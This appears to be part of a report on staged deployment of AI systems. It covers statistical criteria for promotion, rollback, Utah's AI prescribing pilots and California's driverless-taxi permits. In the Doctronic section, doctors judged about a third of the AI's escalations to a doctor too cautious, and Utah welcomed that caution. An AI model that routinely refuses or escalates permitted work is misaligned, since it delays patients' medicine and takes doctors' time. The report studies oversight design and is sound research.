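By the 3/n rule, 1,000 cases without a serious event are only weak evidence that such events are rare. The criterion is still useful because the insurer would know to stop and find the cause after a single serious event.

AWS classifies any increase in an agent's autonomy as a high-risk change, which needs automated tests and then approval from both a technical lead and a business owner. For the insurer, the medical director should have the final say, since a business owner may be judged on savings. If the director is away, the request should go to a named deputy.

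### Why repeated looks produce false passes

Error rates vary by luck from week to week. A manager who checks them every Friday, and promotes the system the first time they look good enough, is waiting for a lucky week. Statisticians know this problem from clinical trials, where researchers may test the growing data several times and stop at the first positive result. Wetterslev, Jakobsen and Gluud (2017), in *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis*, show how often this would make a useless treatment appear to have an effect, if each test used the usual 5% threshold:

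| Times the researchers test the data | Chance of a false positive |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 100 | 37% |

The risk climbs faster if each test uses entirely new cases. Suppose a version's true error rate equals the insurer's limit, so it has a 5% chance of passing any one test. If the insurer runs a new test every month for a year, the chance that the version passes at least once is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. The same calculation applies when developers submit one inadequate version after another, as Sun, Zeng and Wang (2026) explain in *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts*.

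*You Don't Need To Stay in The Loop* (Yu, 2026) describes a robot-control program that succeeded in 63% of 100 trials and became the version that others had to beat. Over 1,200 trials, its success rate was only 56.5%. Yu also simulated a tester who checked the results after every 100 trials and could stop at any time. A new program that was no better than the old one had a 16% chance of being promoted, about three times what the tester intended.

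The simplest remedy is to fix the date and the number of cases in advance and look at the results once. If a long wait would do harm, the organisation can plan a few early looks and require much stronger evidence at each. Wetterslev and colleagues describe a rule that the statistician Richard Peto suggested in 1977. It allows a 0.1% risk of a false positive at each of four early looks and 5% at the final one, so the total risk is at most 5.4%.

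New versions need a different rule, because nobody knows how many there will be. Sun and colleagues freeze each version, test it on new data and lower the permitted risk of a false pass with every attempt, so that the total risk stays below a fixed limit however many versions follow. With a limit of 5%, a simplified form of their rule allows a 3% risk on the first attempt, 0.76% on the second and 0.34% on the third. To show an error rate below 2%, a version that makes no errors would need 173 cases on the first attempt, 242 on the second and 282 on the third. A single test at 5% would need 149, so the protection requires fairly few extra cases.

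In a test of the full method, simulated AI analysts decided whether a drug was equivalent to the original. The target was to wrongly accept no more than 5% of drugs that weren't equivalent. When every update went live unchecked, the rate reached 9.8%. With the method, it was at most 4.5%, although the analysts recognised fewer of the equivalent drugs than they would have with the best choice of updates.

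These limits apply to checks for good results. An organisation should check for harm as often as it can, because a false alarm usually leads only to some extra review. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, guidance on reporting clinical trials, also accepts early checks for safety and recommends that an independent committee carry them out.

### Demotion and rollback

A system may stop performing well enough to justify the authority it was given. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four clinical systems at one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months after launch. All four got worse, even though nobody changed the models or their thresholds.

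One model predicts which hospital patients will suddenly deteriorate. Its AUROC fell from 0.82 in validation to 0.81 in the first six months and 0.78 later. Its calibration slope fell sooner and further, from 1.01 to 0.88 and then 0.71 over the same periods. The ideal slope is 1, and a lower one means the high risk estimates tend to be too high and the low ones too low. Staff who watched only the AUROC would have noticed the problem late.

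Missing and late data were more closely associated with the decline than changes in the patients were. Kopanitsa can't show that these data problems caused the decline, but they are a useful early warning. Staff can see them immediately, whereas the true outcomes took one day to eight weeks to arrive.

A monitoring alert is of little use unless someone has already decided how to respond. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* cites a review in which 84% of frameworks for introducing AI covered planning, but only 24% covered improvement after launch. It found that guidance rarely specifies the threshold at which staff should act or what they should do. According to *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, there is also little direct evidence of how organisations monitor and retire their models in practice.

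The software can automatically restore the approval requirement within seconds, but people then have to read the files. An organisation that has moved its reviewers to other work therefore needs a reserve of trained staff, or a rule about which cases can wait. Without either, managers will be reluctant to act on the alarm.

If an update caused the problem, the organisation can also roll back to the earlier version. AWS recommends making rollback automatic when quality falls below a set level, and testing the procedure every quarter, since teams otherwise discover during an incident that it doesn't work. Rollback may fail because the supplier has withdrawn the old model, for example, or because the old version can't read a database that has since changed. It wouldn't have helped Kopanitsa's four systems, because their models had never changed.

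Neither step repairs decisions that have already taken effect. The organisation should find the last date on which it has good evidence that the system worked, list every decision since then, and review the most harmful kinds first. It can do this only if it recorded which version made each decision. It should correct wrongful refusals and tell the people affected. Wrongful approvals need more care, since a patient may already have booked treatment and would bear the consequences of the organisation's mistake if it withdrew the approval.

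### Arguments against staging

Deploying a system in stages takes time, and people who could have benefited may suffer while they wait. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a model that predicts who will become homeless. From September 2022 to August 2023, its developers ran it silently alongside the existing system for choosing who gets help with rent. The model would have directed help to 17 people whom the existing system missed.

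This is a real drawback, but the developers could count those 17 people only because they had run the trial. Of the 100 people on the model's list, 22 used homelessness services during the year. Before the trial, nobody knew whether the figure would be 22 or 2, and acting on a useless list would have taken help away from others. The developers also planned a randomised trial, because a correct prediction doesn't prove that help with rent would have kept someone housed.

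An organisation can reduce delay by shortening stages where mistakes do little harm. Before a silent trial, it should also decide when to disclose the system's outputs to staff. For example, if the system detects that a patient may be having a heart attack, a doctor on the research team should check and warn the ward, even though that spoils one data point.

Early success can also mislead because organisations tend to start with the easiest cases. Each promotion to a later stage should therefore cover only the kinds of case that the tests included. In the silent trial, the system should process every kind of request, including those that nobody plans to automate yet, so that the organisation learns early where the system performs poorly. A new kind of case should start at the first stage.

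The mix of cases can also change without anyone deciding to expand the deployment. *From prediction to practice* reports a 13-month silent trial of a model that predicts which patients will miss an MRI appointment. Prostate scans made up 2% to 3% of appointments in the training data, 5% during the trial and nearly 10% later. The model's AUROC fell from 0.65 to 0.61, partly because of such changes. An organisation should therefore compare the current mix with the tested one every month.

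Another objection is that staff relax as the system passes each stage. This is likely, because an improving system gives reviewers fewer errors to find, and Anthropic's testers rejected fewer dangerous commands as a session went on. The organisation can plant errors at every stage where people review decisions, and plant more as real ones become rarer.

Pressure to expand is harder to deal with. By the time a system reaches the approval stage, managers may have promised savings and the supplier may be waiting for a larger contract. Promotion can then become a formality, with someone loosening the criteria whenever the system misses them. It helps to put the criteria in writing, so that changing them leaves a record, and to give the decision to someone whose pay doesn't depend on the launch.

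A gate that has never rejected anything deserves suspicion. The final test in Yu's project used tasks that had not been used to choose the program, and the software rejected a program that succeeded in 53.9% of trials because the target was 70%. Most companies would find it harder to reject a system after months of work, so there is a case for outside rules. In Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), Melissa McCradden, who leads a project on silent trials, argues that these trials should become mandatory for medical AI. A legal duty would stop managers from skipping the trials, but managers could still ignore a bad result unless the law also required them to act on it.

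### The insurer's scan requests from start to finish

In the first month, the hypothetical insurer tests its system on past requests. Independent doctors disagree with 15 of 1,500 approvals, or 1%. The upper limit for that rate is about 1.6%, so the version moves on to a silent trial.

The silent trial lasts two months, and the version fails. Doctors reviewing 1,000 approvals find 31 errors. In most of these errors, the system missed that the patient had recently had the same scan, because a hospital group had moved that information to a new form. None of the approvals has reached patients or their doctors. The developers connect the new form, which creates a new version, and spend the fourth month testing it on a fresh set of past requests.

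A second silent trial runs through months five and six, and doctors find eight errors in 1,000 approvals. Under the insurer's stricter standard for a second attempt, the upper limit on the error rate is about 1.8%, just below the 2% allowed. But four of the errors are among 100 requests with handwritten notes. The upper limit for that group is nearly 9%, far above the 5% allowed, so people keep deciding those requests. The medical director signs the promotion for the others, about 1,350 approvals a month.

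For the next two months, a reviewer checks every approval before it takes effect. The insurer plants 100 wrong approvals, and reviewers catch 60. At the error rate from the silent trial, the system would make about 12 real errors in 2,700 approvals, and the reviewers would catch about seven. If they also wrongly block 1% of the correct approvals, they would delay scans for about 27 patients who should have them. The reviewers are probably doing more harm than good, which supports letting approvals take effect without review.

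In months nine and ten, approvals go out within minutes, and a reviewer reads each file by the next working day. One clinic discovers that requests mentioning a locked knee always pass, and the phrase soon appears in most of its requests. Reviewers notice, and the insurer goes back to holding that clinic's requests until a reviewer approves them. The rest meet the criteria, and from month 11 reviewers read a random 300 approvals a month, which takes 30 hours instead of 135.

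Four months later, on a Tuesday, an alarm goes off because the share of requests that arrive without a record of earlier scans has jumped from 2% to 9%. A hospital group's software change the previous Friday caused the jump. Automatic approvals stop, and reviewers from another team cover the extra work, which would come to 105 hours over a full month. Returning to the earlier version of the system wouldn't help, since it would lack the same records.

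A doctor rereads the 190 or so approvals issued since the change, which takes 19 hours, and finds 11 that were wrong. The insurer pays for the scans already done. For the others, the doctor phones the clinics to discuss whether the patient still needs the scan, but doesn't withdraw any approval. Developers then repair the connection to the hospitals' records. Because this creates a new version, the system is tested again on past cases and in a silent trial while people decide the requests.

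## What staged deployments have shown in prescribing and driverless taxis

Utah and California have introduced AI systems to the public in stages. In Utah, one AI system renews existing prescriptions, and another has written new prescriptions for acne since October 2026. The amount of medical review decreases with each stage. California grants driverless taxi companies one permit at a time, and in 2023 it took permits away from one company.

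### Utah's first prescribing pilot

Doctronic is an online health company that offers chatbot medical advice and video visits with doctors. In its Utah pilot, an AI system handles prescription renewals for about 190 common drugs, including blood pressure pills, antidepressants and blood thinners. The patient proves their identity, photographs the pill bottle and answers questions about side effects, other medicines and recent illnesses. The system also checks Surescripts, a network that holds prescription records. It then either recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor. It is not allowed to change a dose, start a new drug or renew controlled substances.

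Utah normally leaves prescribing decisions to licensed professionals. A 2024 law lets the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy waive such rules for a company during a trial, and patients began using Doctronic's system around the start of 2026.

News reports differ on how much of its work doctors check. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* has them reviewing the first 250 prescriptions in each class of drug. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the second phase as a check of 10% of cases. Neither matches the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, which the parties signed in October 2025 despite its title. It sets three phases:

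- For the first 250 patients, whatever drugs they take, a doctor reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
- For the next 1,000 patients, renewals go out immediately and a doctor reviews every decision afterwards.
- After that, doctors review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

The amount of review each drug gets depends heavily on whether reviews are counted by drug class or by patient. The drug list has at least nine classes, so counting by class would require at least 2,250 reviews before any class was released. Counting by patient gives little more than one patient per drug on average, although some patients renew several drugs. Common drugs will take up most of the 250, so doctors may see very few renewals of a particular blood thinner before the phase ends.

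The agreement also lacks a promotion criterion in the strict sense. It lists what Doctronic must measure, such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but sets no score the system must reach. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) says the system must demonstrate "consistent safety" before phase two. Without a required score, officials could accept almost any result as consistent enough.

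Doctronic's main evidence before launch was its own study of 500 urgent-care visits, in which the AI's treatment plan matched the doctor's in 99.2% of cases, though its leading diagnosis matched in only 81%. Urgent care deals with new complaints, while a prescription renewal depends on whether an old treatment still suits the patient. The study was a reason to try the system on renewals under full review, but it couldn't show that the system was ready to approve them alone.

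### The first five months

In May 2026 the state published results from phase one. The AI advised renewal in 72% of cases, and the first doctor agreed with 91% of that advice. In the other 9%, the first doctor wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, and a second doctor reviewed the case. The first or second doctor accepted the renewal in 97% of cases. The AI escalated the remaining 28% of requests to a doctor, and doctors considered 31% of those escalations too cautious.

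Out of 100 requests, that comes to roughly:

| What happened | Requests |
|---|---|
| The AI advised renewal and the first doctor agreed | 66 |
| The AI advised renewal, and only the second doctor agreed | 4 |
| The AI advised renewal and neither doctor agreed | 2 |
| The AI escalated the case and the doctor agreed with that | 19 |
| The AI escalated the case and the doctor thought it too cautious | 9 |

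The 97% is generous because a second doctor looked only at renewals that the first had questioned. If two doctors each independently questioned 9% of renewals, the same system would score 91% on one doctor's opinion, 99% if either doctor's acceptance were enough, and 83% if both had to accept.

The reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, and the company needs good results to reach the next phase. The state has since started an independent review. Fierce Healthcare also cautions that the sample was small. Even with 200 recommended renewals, an observed agreement rate of 91% would be compatible with a true rate from about 86% to 95%.

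The system's caution is easier to interpret. An unnecessary escalation takes a doctor's time and may delay a patient's medicine, but a doctor still looks at the case. Utah called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system and said it wasn't rushing to reduce it, according to the data sheet quoted in TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*.

### Why agreement is not correctness

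The reviewing doctors judged each renewal on the information that the AI had gathered. Suppose a patient takes metformin, a diabetes drug that can become unsafe when the kidneys fail, and doesn't know that a recent blood test showed kidney damage. The AI recommends a renewal, the doctor reads the same answers and agrees, and the renewal counts as a success in the data sheet. The Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026) show that Alan Smith, who chairs Utah's Medical Licensing Board, raised this problem in May, when he pointed out that patients may leave out part of their history, intentionally or not.

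Agreement rates are also as ambiguous as override rates. Doctors might accept 95% of a system's proposals and wrongly object to 1% of the sound ones. The system would then be wrong in about 4% of cases if they catch every error, but in about 21% if they catch only a fifth. Planting errors among the proposals would show what share the doctors catch, but neither Doctronic's agreement nor its published results mention doing this.

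*Healthcare AI*, a State of Utah slide deck for the licensing board, reports that doctors agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with one another, which is a better comparison than the 91% figure alone. This suggests that the AI's advice falls within the normal range of medical opinion. But doctors often renew prescriptions quickly and with incomplete records, so matching them doesn't prove that a renewal was right. Independent doctors would have to check a sample of decisions against full medical records and track the patients' outcomes.

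About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, reported no serious safety incidents and rated the disagreements between doctors and the AI as minor-to-moderate risk at most. Because doctors had to authorise every renewal, this record can't show how many incidents the AI would have caused alone. The page also reported that outside testers found weaknesses when they deliberately tried to misuse the system, though the state thinks the safeguards make harm to ordinary users unlikely.

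### The licensing board's demand

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They had learned of it only after it went live. They argued that each renewal requires a clinical reassessment, because patients develop side effects, start other drugs and may stay on an outdated treatment for years. Smith told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that patients' histories often change within six months, and that a blood thinner can become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer.

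The state refused the next day, mainly because a doctor still reviewed every renewal before it reached a pharmacy. It added that medical specialists had examined the plan before launch and complained that board members had written their letter outside a public meeting. On 21 May the board ratified the letter unanimously in public and voted to hold a joint meeting with the AI office.

The state had a good argument against stopping phase one, since patients were getting at least one medical review. But the board's objection is stronger for phase two, when a patient may take the drug before a doctor sees the case. The American College of Physicians therefore asked the board to oppose autonomous renewals until independently validated evidence shows they are safe. Public Citizen, an advocacy group, objects to such staged designs because human review becomes occasional. Review becomes occasional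 in any staged deployment that succeeds, so it is more useful to ask how strong the evidence must be before review is reduced.

The dispute led to changes. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), dated 6 May, proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, from the list. It also called for extra questions before each renewal of three drugs that prevent blood clots, and for a doctor's visit after about 90 days. Doctronic's terms of service had claimed the company couldn't be liable for malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office wanted the malpractice clause deleted and the cap lifted for renewals under the pilot.

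The memorandum is less convincing on medical records. It concedes that missing records matter most in chronic disease, which is what the pilot treats, but recommends encouraging patients to share their records instead of requiring it. One reason it gives is that the drug list already leaves out the medicines for which recent tests matter most. Yet it also asks for up-to-date laboratory results before the system renews the clot-preventing drugs, and for a blood test with the diuretic chlorthalidone. For those drugs, at least, these proposals undermine the office's argument that the list had removed the need for records. Its best reason for not requiring records in every case is that doing so could limit access to care, since by one estimate 22% of Utah adults have no regular primary care provider.

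About seven months into the partnership, Fierce Healthcare reported that the pilot was still in phase one. In November, HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reported that Utah had kept the programme but dropped two drugs from the list. The state's slides mention only one dropped drug, while The Philadelphia Inquirer mentions several. The original agreement ran for 12 months from October 2025 and could be extended once, by up to a year.

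### Scope creep

Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy at Stanford, warned about scope creep in a JAMA Health Forum commentary. According to TechTarget, she is concerned that once people have accepted an AI system, its supplier may be able to change it substantially with less scrutiny than it first faced.

Doctronic has already described changes it would like to make. Co-founder Adam Oskowitz said the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, which would create a new version. Co-founder Matt Pavelle hopes to add injectable drugs for diabetes and weight loss, which would be a new use. The agreement restricts the AI to the listed drugs and requires written approval for changes to the plan. It also provides for regular updates to the system but doesn't describe a test that each new version must pass.

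If Doctronic changes the system after 200 patients and the count toward 250 continues, doctors will review the new version's renewals for only 50 patients before it starts issuing them alone. A stricter rule would restart the count after any change that could alter a decision.

Making the system less cautious could also let through requests that a doctor should review. Out of every 100 requests, doctors judged about 9 escalations unnecessary and 19 appropriate. If a less cautious setting let through all 9 but also a tenth of the 19, about 2 in every 100 requests would be renewed without the doctor's review they needed.

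Utah's programme as a whole faces the same pressure. In its slides, the state asks the licensing board to help evaluate about 40 new pilot proposals. If each pilot had only 250 patients in its first phase, doctors would have to review 10,000 patients' cases, and officials would have to judge 40 sets of results.

### The acne pilot

Utah's later agreements have firmer criteria. The Utah Department of Commerce requires Legion, a company whose AI renews mental health prescriptions, to reach more than 98% agreement between the AI and doctors on the first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000.

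Nolla Health's pilot, which began on 5 October 2026, gives an AI system new authority to write first-time prescriptions. Adults with mild or moderate acne scan their faces with an app and answer questions about their health. The system scores the acne and chooses from eight creams and gels. It may not prescribe pills or treat severe acne. Zach Boyd, who directs Utah's AI office, told KPCW that acne is comparatively low risk (*Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes*, 2026). The most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling, so acne is a more cautious starting point than a list of drugs that includes blood thinners.

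| | Doctronic | Nolla |
|---|---|---|
| Review before the prescription goes out | First 250 patients | First 100 patients, by two doctors |
| Review of every case afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 400 patients, weekly |
| Later review | 5% to 10% a month | At least 10% a month |
| Agreement needed to advance | No figure | 95% |
| Other condition | "Consistent safety" | No missed case that required a doctor |

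Utah must approve each step, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), which also describes the two doctors and the conditions for advancing. HealthDay gives the patient numbers and the weekly schedule, but KDXU's *Utah First to Launch Acne A.I. Prescriptions* reports daily reviews in the second phase and a weekly sample later. Nolla must also report adverse events to the state within 24 hours, according to Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah*.

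Two other changes respond to faults in the Doctronic pilot. Nolla met the licensing board before it got permission, and a doctor the board chose oversees the reviews. Utah's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) forbids Nolla from using its terms of service to disclaim liability for harm caused by the AI's outputs.

### What 100 or 250 cases can prove

If doctors agree with 95 of Nolla's first 100 prescriptions, the true agreement rate could plausibly be from about 89% to 98%. A system with a true rate of 93% would have a 29% chance of reaching 95. NDTV Profit's *AI Is Now Writing Prescriptions For Acne In This US State* reports that Nolla's system agreed with doctors in more than 96% of cases in the company's own tests. If its true rate in Utah is 96%, it still has about a 21% chance of falling short of 95. The test can stop a very poor system, but it often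 can't distinguish a system slightly below the target from one slightly above it.

Legion's larger samples give a more precise estimate of the agreement rate. The lowest passing result, agreement on 246 of 250 requests, is compatible with a true rate from about 96% to 99.6%. Agreement on 991 of the next 1,000 would narrow that range to between 98.3% and 99.6%.

Under Nolla's rule, a single missed case blocks promotion, but how strict this is depends on how many such cases the system sees. Suppose 10 of the first 100 patients are pregnant or have another condition that should send them to a doctor, and the system stops all 10. It could still miss up to about 26% of such patients in the long run. The state could learn much more by testing the system on several hundred invented cases of this kind before anyone relies on it.

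Serious harm is rarer, so it is harder to measure in a small pilot. By the 3/n rule, if 250 patients have no serious events, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2%. If none of the 1,250 patients in Doctronic's first two phases had a serious event, that limit would fall to 0.24%. With 100,000 people using the service each year, up to 240 of them could still suffer one. The limit would apply to the AI working alone only if it had worked that way throughout the pilot and somebody had noticed every serious event.

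Later sampling can also miss rare faults. If Nolla's system wrote 1,000 prescriptions a month and 1% had a particular fault, a 10% sample would have about a 63% chance of including at least one of them. A 5% sample, which Doctronic's agreement allows, would have about a 40% chance. Small pilots are still worth running because they reveal common failures, but they can't justify removing review for drugs that cause rare but potentially fatal harm.

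### California's permits for driverless taxis

Driverless taxis have gone through a longer series of stages. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a car may drive on public roads without a person at the wheel, and the Public Utilities Commission decides whether it may carry passengers and charge them.

| Stage | What the DMV allows | What the commission can allow |
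|---|---|---|
| Testing with a safety driver | Driving with a trained person ready to take over | Free rides |
| Driverless testing | Driving with nobody at the wheel | Free rides |
| Driverless deployment | Driving as a public service | Paid rides |

Permits can also limit where, when and how fast the cars drive. In June 2022 Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, became the first company allowed to charge for driverless rides in San Francisco. Its permit covered only part of the city, from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m., at up to 30 miles per hour. In August 2023 the commission voted three to one to let Cruise and its rival Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, charge for rides throughout the city at any hour. San Francisco officials had objected that driverless cars were obstructing fire engines, but the city could not veto the decision.

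### Cruise loses its permits

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet, because its software had mistaken the collision for a side impact.

On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and deployment, saying that the cars were unsafe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. According to the DMV, Cruise had first shown officials a video that ended before the car dragged the pedestrian. Cruise said it had shown them the full video. A law firm hired by Cruise later found that employees had tried to play the full video at meetings with regulators, sometimes over a poor internet connection, but had not pointed out the dragging. In 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that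 it had submitted a false report about the crash.

Cruise kept its permit to test with safety drivers, so this was a demotion rather than a complete ban. One crash is weak evidence of an average crash rate, but the DMV didn't need a new average to act. The crash exposed a fault in software that the whole fleet shared, and Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars to fix it. The dispute over the video also made it harder for regulators to trust the evidence that had supported earlier promotions. Cruise never returned to driverless service in California, and General Motors stopped funding its taxi business in December 2024.

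Cruise's driverless cars kept carrying passengers for the 22 days between the crash and the suspension. A regulator could shorten that period by requiring a company to hand over all recordings of a serious crash immediately and to bring back safety drivers until officials have seen the recordings.

### Waymo's expansion and its safety figures

Waymo kept its permits and expanded. The commission approved paid service in Los Angeles and on the peninsula south of San Francisco in March 2024. In November 2025 Waymo began offering passengers freeway trips, after years of limiting its public service to slower roads.

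Waymo publishes its crash rates beside estimates for human drivers in the same cities. By September 2025, its cars had driven about 127 million miles with nobody at the wheel. They had roughly 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury than estimated for human drivers, and about 80% fewer causing any injury. In a separate study of liability claims over 25.3 million miles, Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re counted two claims for injury, compared with about 26 expected from human drivers over the same distance. Claims don't depend on the same crash reports, so the study supports the main finding, although Waymo took part in both.

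Critics question the comparison. Human drivers don't report every minor crash, so Waymo has to estimate the missing ones. Its cars are also newer than average, and the human figures include people who drive drunk or very tired. Including those drivers is fair if the taxis replace them, but the comparison doesn't show that Waymo is safer than a sober professional driver. These problems could reduce the estimated benefit, but they are unlikely to account for a gap as large as 80% or 90%.

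A lower death rate is harder to demonstrate because deaths are rare, at about 1.2 per 100 million miles on American roads. The research organisation RAND calculated in 2016 that a fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate was no higher than the human average at the time. Even 127 million miles without a death would rule out only rates above about 2.4 per 100 million, twice the recent human average. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, has long warned against treating fewer minor crashes as proof of fewer deaths.

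Injury figures also leave out dangerous behaviour that hasn't yet hurt anyone. In autumn 2025, for example, the school district in Austin, Texas, reported about 20 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing stopped school buses. Some happened after Waymo had changed the software to prevent them, and in December the company issued a recall to correct the fault.

### Crashes are easier to count than bad prescriptions

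Driverless taxis produce far more evidence than the prescribing pilots. Human drivers would have had several hundred injury crashes over 127 million miles, enough to detect a large improvement. If a prescribing system seriously harmed one patient in 1,000, a pilot with 250 patients would have about a 78% chance of seeing no serious harm. Even a long driving record is weaker evidence of safety in new conditions. Driving in cities provides little evidence about safety on freeways, just as renewing prescriptions for blood pressure pills provides little evidence about safety with blood thinners.

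A crash also leaves damage, witnesses and sensor recordings, and companies must report serious crashes to the federal government. A bad renewal may cause harm months later, at a hospital where the staff don't know about the pilot. The patient may blame the illness, and the doctor may not know who renewed the drug. Utah's labeling of AI renewals for pharmacists helps, but pharmacists don't usually see what happens afterwards. The state could look for hidden harm by comparing hospital visits by the pilot's patients with visits by similar patients whose doctors renewed the same drugs. This comparison would require thousands of patients and their consent, and should also count people who fell ill because they ran out of medicine.

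That comparison would also supply a human baseline, which prescribing lacks. Police reports and insurance claims give a reasonable estimate of how often human drivers crash. According to Utah's memorandum, there is little precise national data on how thoroughly doctors review renewals. Nobody can tell whether an AI system does better than doctors without knowing how often doctors renew a drug they should have stopped.

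The two states also differ in who decides whether a system can advance. A California taxi company needs permission from two agencies, and the commission votes in public. In Utah, the AI office negotiates the waiver, judges the results and decides with the licensing division whether to reduce review. The medical board only advises. The office can end a pilot at any time and for any reason, but officials who have championed a programme may be slow to do so.

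Both states rely on companies for much of their evidence, and the Cruise case shows that this can fail badly. Utah partly addresses the problem by having a board-appointed doctor oversee Nolla's reviews. This safeguard would be stronger if the doctor could choose which cases to examine, see the patients' full records and send the findings directly to the state.
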